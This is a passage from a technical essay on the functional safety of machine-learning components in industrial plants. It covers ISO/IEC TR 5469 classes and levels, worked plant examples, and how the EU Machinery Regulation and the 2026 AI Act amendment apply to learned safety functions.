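The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI itself. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards alone. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

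The level and class together determine what is acceptable. Class I technology can follow the existing standards at any level. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology must meet additional requirements that depend on the level, and Class III technology is unsuitable. At level D the class hardly matters, because conventional measures around the AI provide the protection. Flehmig and colleagues note that a level D model may even keep updating itself during operation.

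The class depends on both the model and its task, so different neural networks can fall into different classes. A small network with proven output limits is easier to justify as Class II than a large one that interprets camera images. Someone still has to justify the classification, and two assessors may disagree.

### Three uses on a plant

A setpoint optimiser can qualify for level D if it is separate from the safety functions and its behaviour is limited enough. On the pipe line, the emergency stop and the pressure shutdown are separate from the optimiser because they have their own sensors and logic. But the policy still affects how often the shutdown has to act.

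Under IEC 61508, a plant may not assume that its control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless engineers develop it as a safety-related system. The earlier calculation for the barrel allowed the policy to drive the pressure to the shutdown limit once in 10,000 hours. The plant can rely on that figure without giving the policy a SIL, but it still needs evidence for it. If the calculation had allowed only one such event in a million hours, the policy would have become part of the safety case, and the plant would have done better to improve the shutdown.

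Flehmig and colleagues designed an operator aid for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, the aid estimates the leak rate and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, whereas a conventional simulation takes hours. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the flammable limit, when an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves. Flehmig and colleagues assign the aid to level D because the shutdown uses conventional logic and does not depend on the forecast.

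The aid and the shutdown share their sensors, so a faulty sensor can both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown. A plant should therefore not count the operators' early action as a second, independent protection. If the plant does rely on that action to reach its safety target, the aid no longer belongs at level D.

The reported accuracy also supports keeping the aid out of the safety function. The aid's mean error in hydrogen concentration is about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If these figures are volume fractions, the error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4% at which hydrogen becomes flammable. The test data came from an open-ended channel, not a ship, so the error on board could be larger.

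A learned emergency stop is at level A1. It would probably be a camera that detects a person in danger, since an ordinary stop button needs no learning. If the camera uses a large image network, it may well be in Class III, which TR 5469 does not support at this level. The plant can keep a certified light curtain and let the camera trigger additional stops. The light curtain still works if the camera misses someone, but false alarms from the camera reduce production.

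TR 5469 suggests three ways to arrange a system around a model: a conventional backup, a supervisor that enforces limits, and several models that vote. The first two resemble the fallback controllers and runtime guards described earlier. Voting helps less if the models were trained on the same data.

TR 5469 is a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements, so a supplier can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development. A plant that buys a learned safety function currently has no finished international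 standard to cite for the learned part.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are mostly voluntary, but machines sold or put into service in the EU must meet legal requirements. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will set these requirements, replacing a directive from 2006. The regulation applies to manufacturers, including plants that build machines for their own use.

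Several of its rules cover the whole control system, while others cover only safety functions. Some apply only to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ("self-evolving" in the table).

| Duty | Ordinary control | Safety functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns | Yes | Yes |
| Let the machine stop once someone has given a stop command | Yes | Yes |
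| Collect evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | If self-evolving and designed for autonomy | If self-evolving and designed for autonomy |
| Keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload | No | Yes |
| Keep data on safety-related decisions for one year | No | If self-evolving, designed for autonomy and based on software |
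| Have a notified body assess the system | Not because of the learned model | If self-evolving and based on machine learning |

For a self-evolving safety function, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can choose between an examination of the design, an assessment of its full quality system and an examination of each unit. The notified body's assessment can be confined to the learned safety system. An extruder with a learned policy and a conventional emergency stop is on neither of the regulation's lists of machines with special procedures, so its manufacturer can assess it internally.

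The task limit is consistent with the earlier proposal to approve arrangements in advance. If the manufacturer defines the task as making pipe from five grades with four dies, a policy may choose among those combinations but may not try a sixth grade. The regulation also allows a machine in automatic mode to restart or change its operating conditions without a person, provided this creates no hazard. Automatic reconfiguration is therefore legal in principle, but showing that it creates no hazard is difficult.

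The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a policy that learns during operation, but probably not a network with fixed weights, because the rules on risk assessment refer to behaviour that evolves over the machine's life. However, someone could read it as covering any behaviour that came from machine learning. The distinction is also less clear if software updates replace the fixed weights every month. A manufacturer of a learned safety function should ask a notified body before choosing the narrower, cheaper interpretation.

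#### When a change makes the plant a manufacturer

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine and has to carry out a new conformity assessment. The definition covers digital changes as well as physical ones, but a change must meet all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
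- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Routine retraining within fixed setpoint limits normally meets none of them if the manufacturer planned for it. According to the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. A plant should therefore ask its supplier to include retraining and its limits in that assessment.

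Suppose a plant instead raises the permitted speed of a robot beside the line, a change the robot's manufacturer did not foresee. A worker can no longer step clear in time, so the plant has to add a light curtain and change the safety controller to process its signal. This is a substantial modification, and if it affects only the robot, the duties cover the robot and not the whole line.

Because of the third condition, a software change can increase the risk without counting as a substantial modification. This happens when the change doesn't require a new guard, for example because stricter working instructions are enough to control the risk. The plant still has to protect its workers under workplace safety law, so this classification is a poor reason to skip a hazard analysis.

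### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply its high-risk requirements directly to some learned safety components in machinery. These requirements include risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the requirements that apply directly.

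Sources differ on when the regulation was adopted. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, gives the date as 29 May 2026. According to the official text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

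The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery counts as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or itself a product covered by the machinery rules, and the product must need a third-party assessment. The amendment defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Its recitals exclude AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or user assistance from the first part of this definition.

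The exclusion helps the supplier of a setpoint optimiser, but the optimiser could still fall into the second group if a wrong setpoint could injure someone because the machine has no adequate shutdown. An independent safety function therefore protects people and makes the legal position clearer.

The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

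Despite the change, the AI Act's high-risk rules will still apply directly to pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, from August 2028. Safety components in the supply of gas, heating, water or electricity are a separate category, to which the rules apply from 2 December 2027. A chemical plant or an energy supplier may therefore have to follow the AI Act itself even though a maker of packaging machines does not.

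#### The dispute over duplicate rules

Machinery manufacturers argued that two overlapping laws would make them assess and document the same product twice. The burden could be considerable, since about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the end of overlapping machinery rules as one of the main results.

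The European Trade Union Confederation objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that nobody knows how completely its safeguards will be carried over into the Machinery Regulation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would show why.

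The AI Act lets manufacturers include its risk and quality requirements in their existing procedures, as the amendment acknowledges. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but a company may still have to deal with two sets of rules and two interpretations of them.

Their description of the gap is somewhat too bleak. The AI Act's high-risk rules for machinery were not due to apply until August 2027. The amendment postponed them to August 2028 for other products as well, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission is late or leaves something out. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require some learned safety systems to keep decision data for a year. However, those data are only for manufacturers to demonstrate compliance to authorities, so a forklift driver or safety representative may not get to see them.

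The temporary arrangement also leaves manufacturers with little agreed guidance on how a learned model can meet the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, a manufacturer may use those developed for the AI Act to show that its product complies. According to European Parliament Research, only one of these, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out that the essential safety requirements still apply in full.

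### Guidance and rules outside the EU

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published non-binding joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that people should remain responsible for safety.

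This advice rules out a language model that decides whether a line may restart with someone inside the guard, but not one that chooses purity targets behind a gate, as in Rosenthal's simulated column. It is less clear whether the advice rules out a language model that drafts interlock logic for an engineer. The engineer makes the final decision, but an error they miss may stay in the safety function for years, so the draft needs the same review and testing as any other safety software.

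Japan's guidelines for learned models in plants are official but voluntary. Its 2025 law to promote AI sets national policy and contains no penalties for companies that break it. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but they cover services offered to the public and don't apply to a model that a factory uses only internally. China has adopted IEC 61508 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 20438. Manufacturers in both countries must still meet the Machinery Regulation if they sell machines in the EU.
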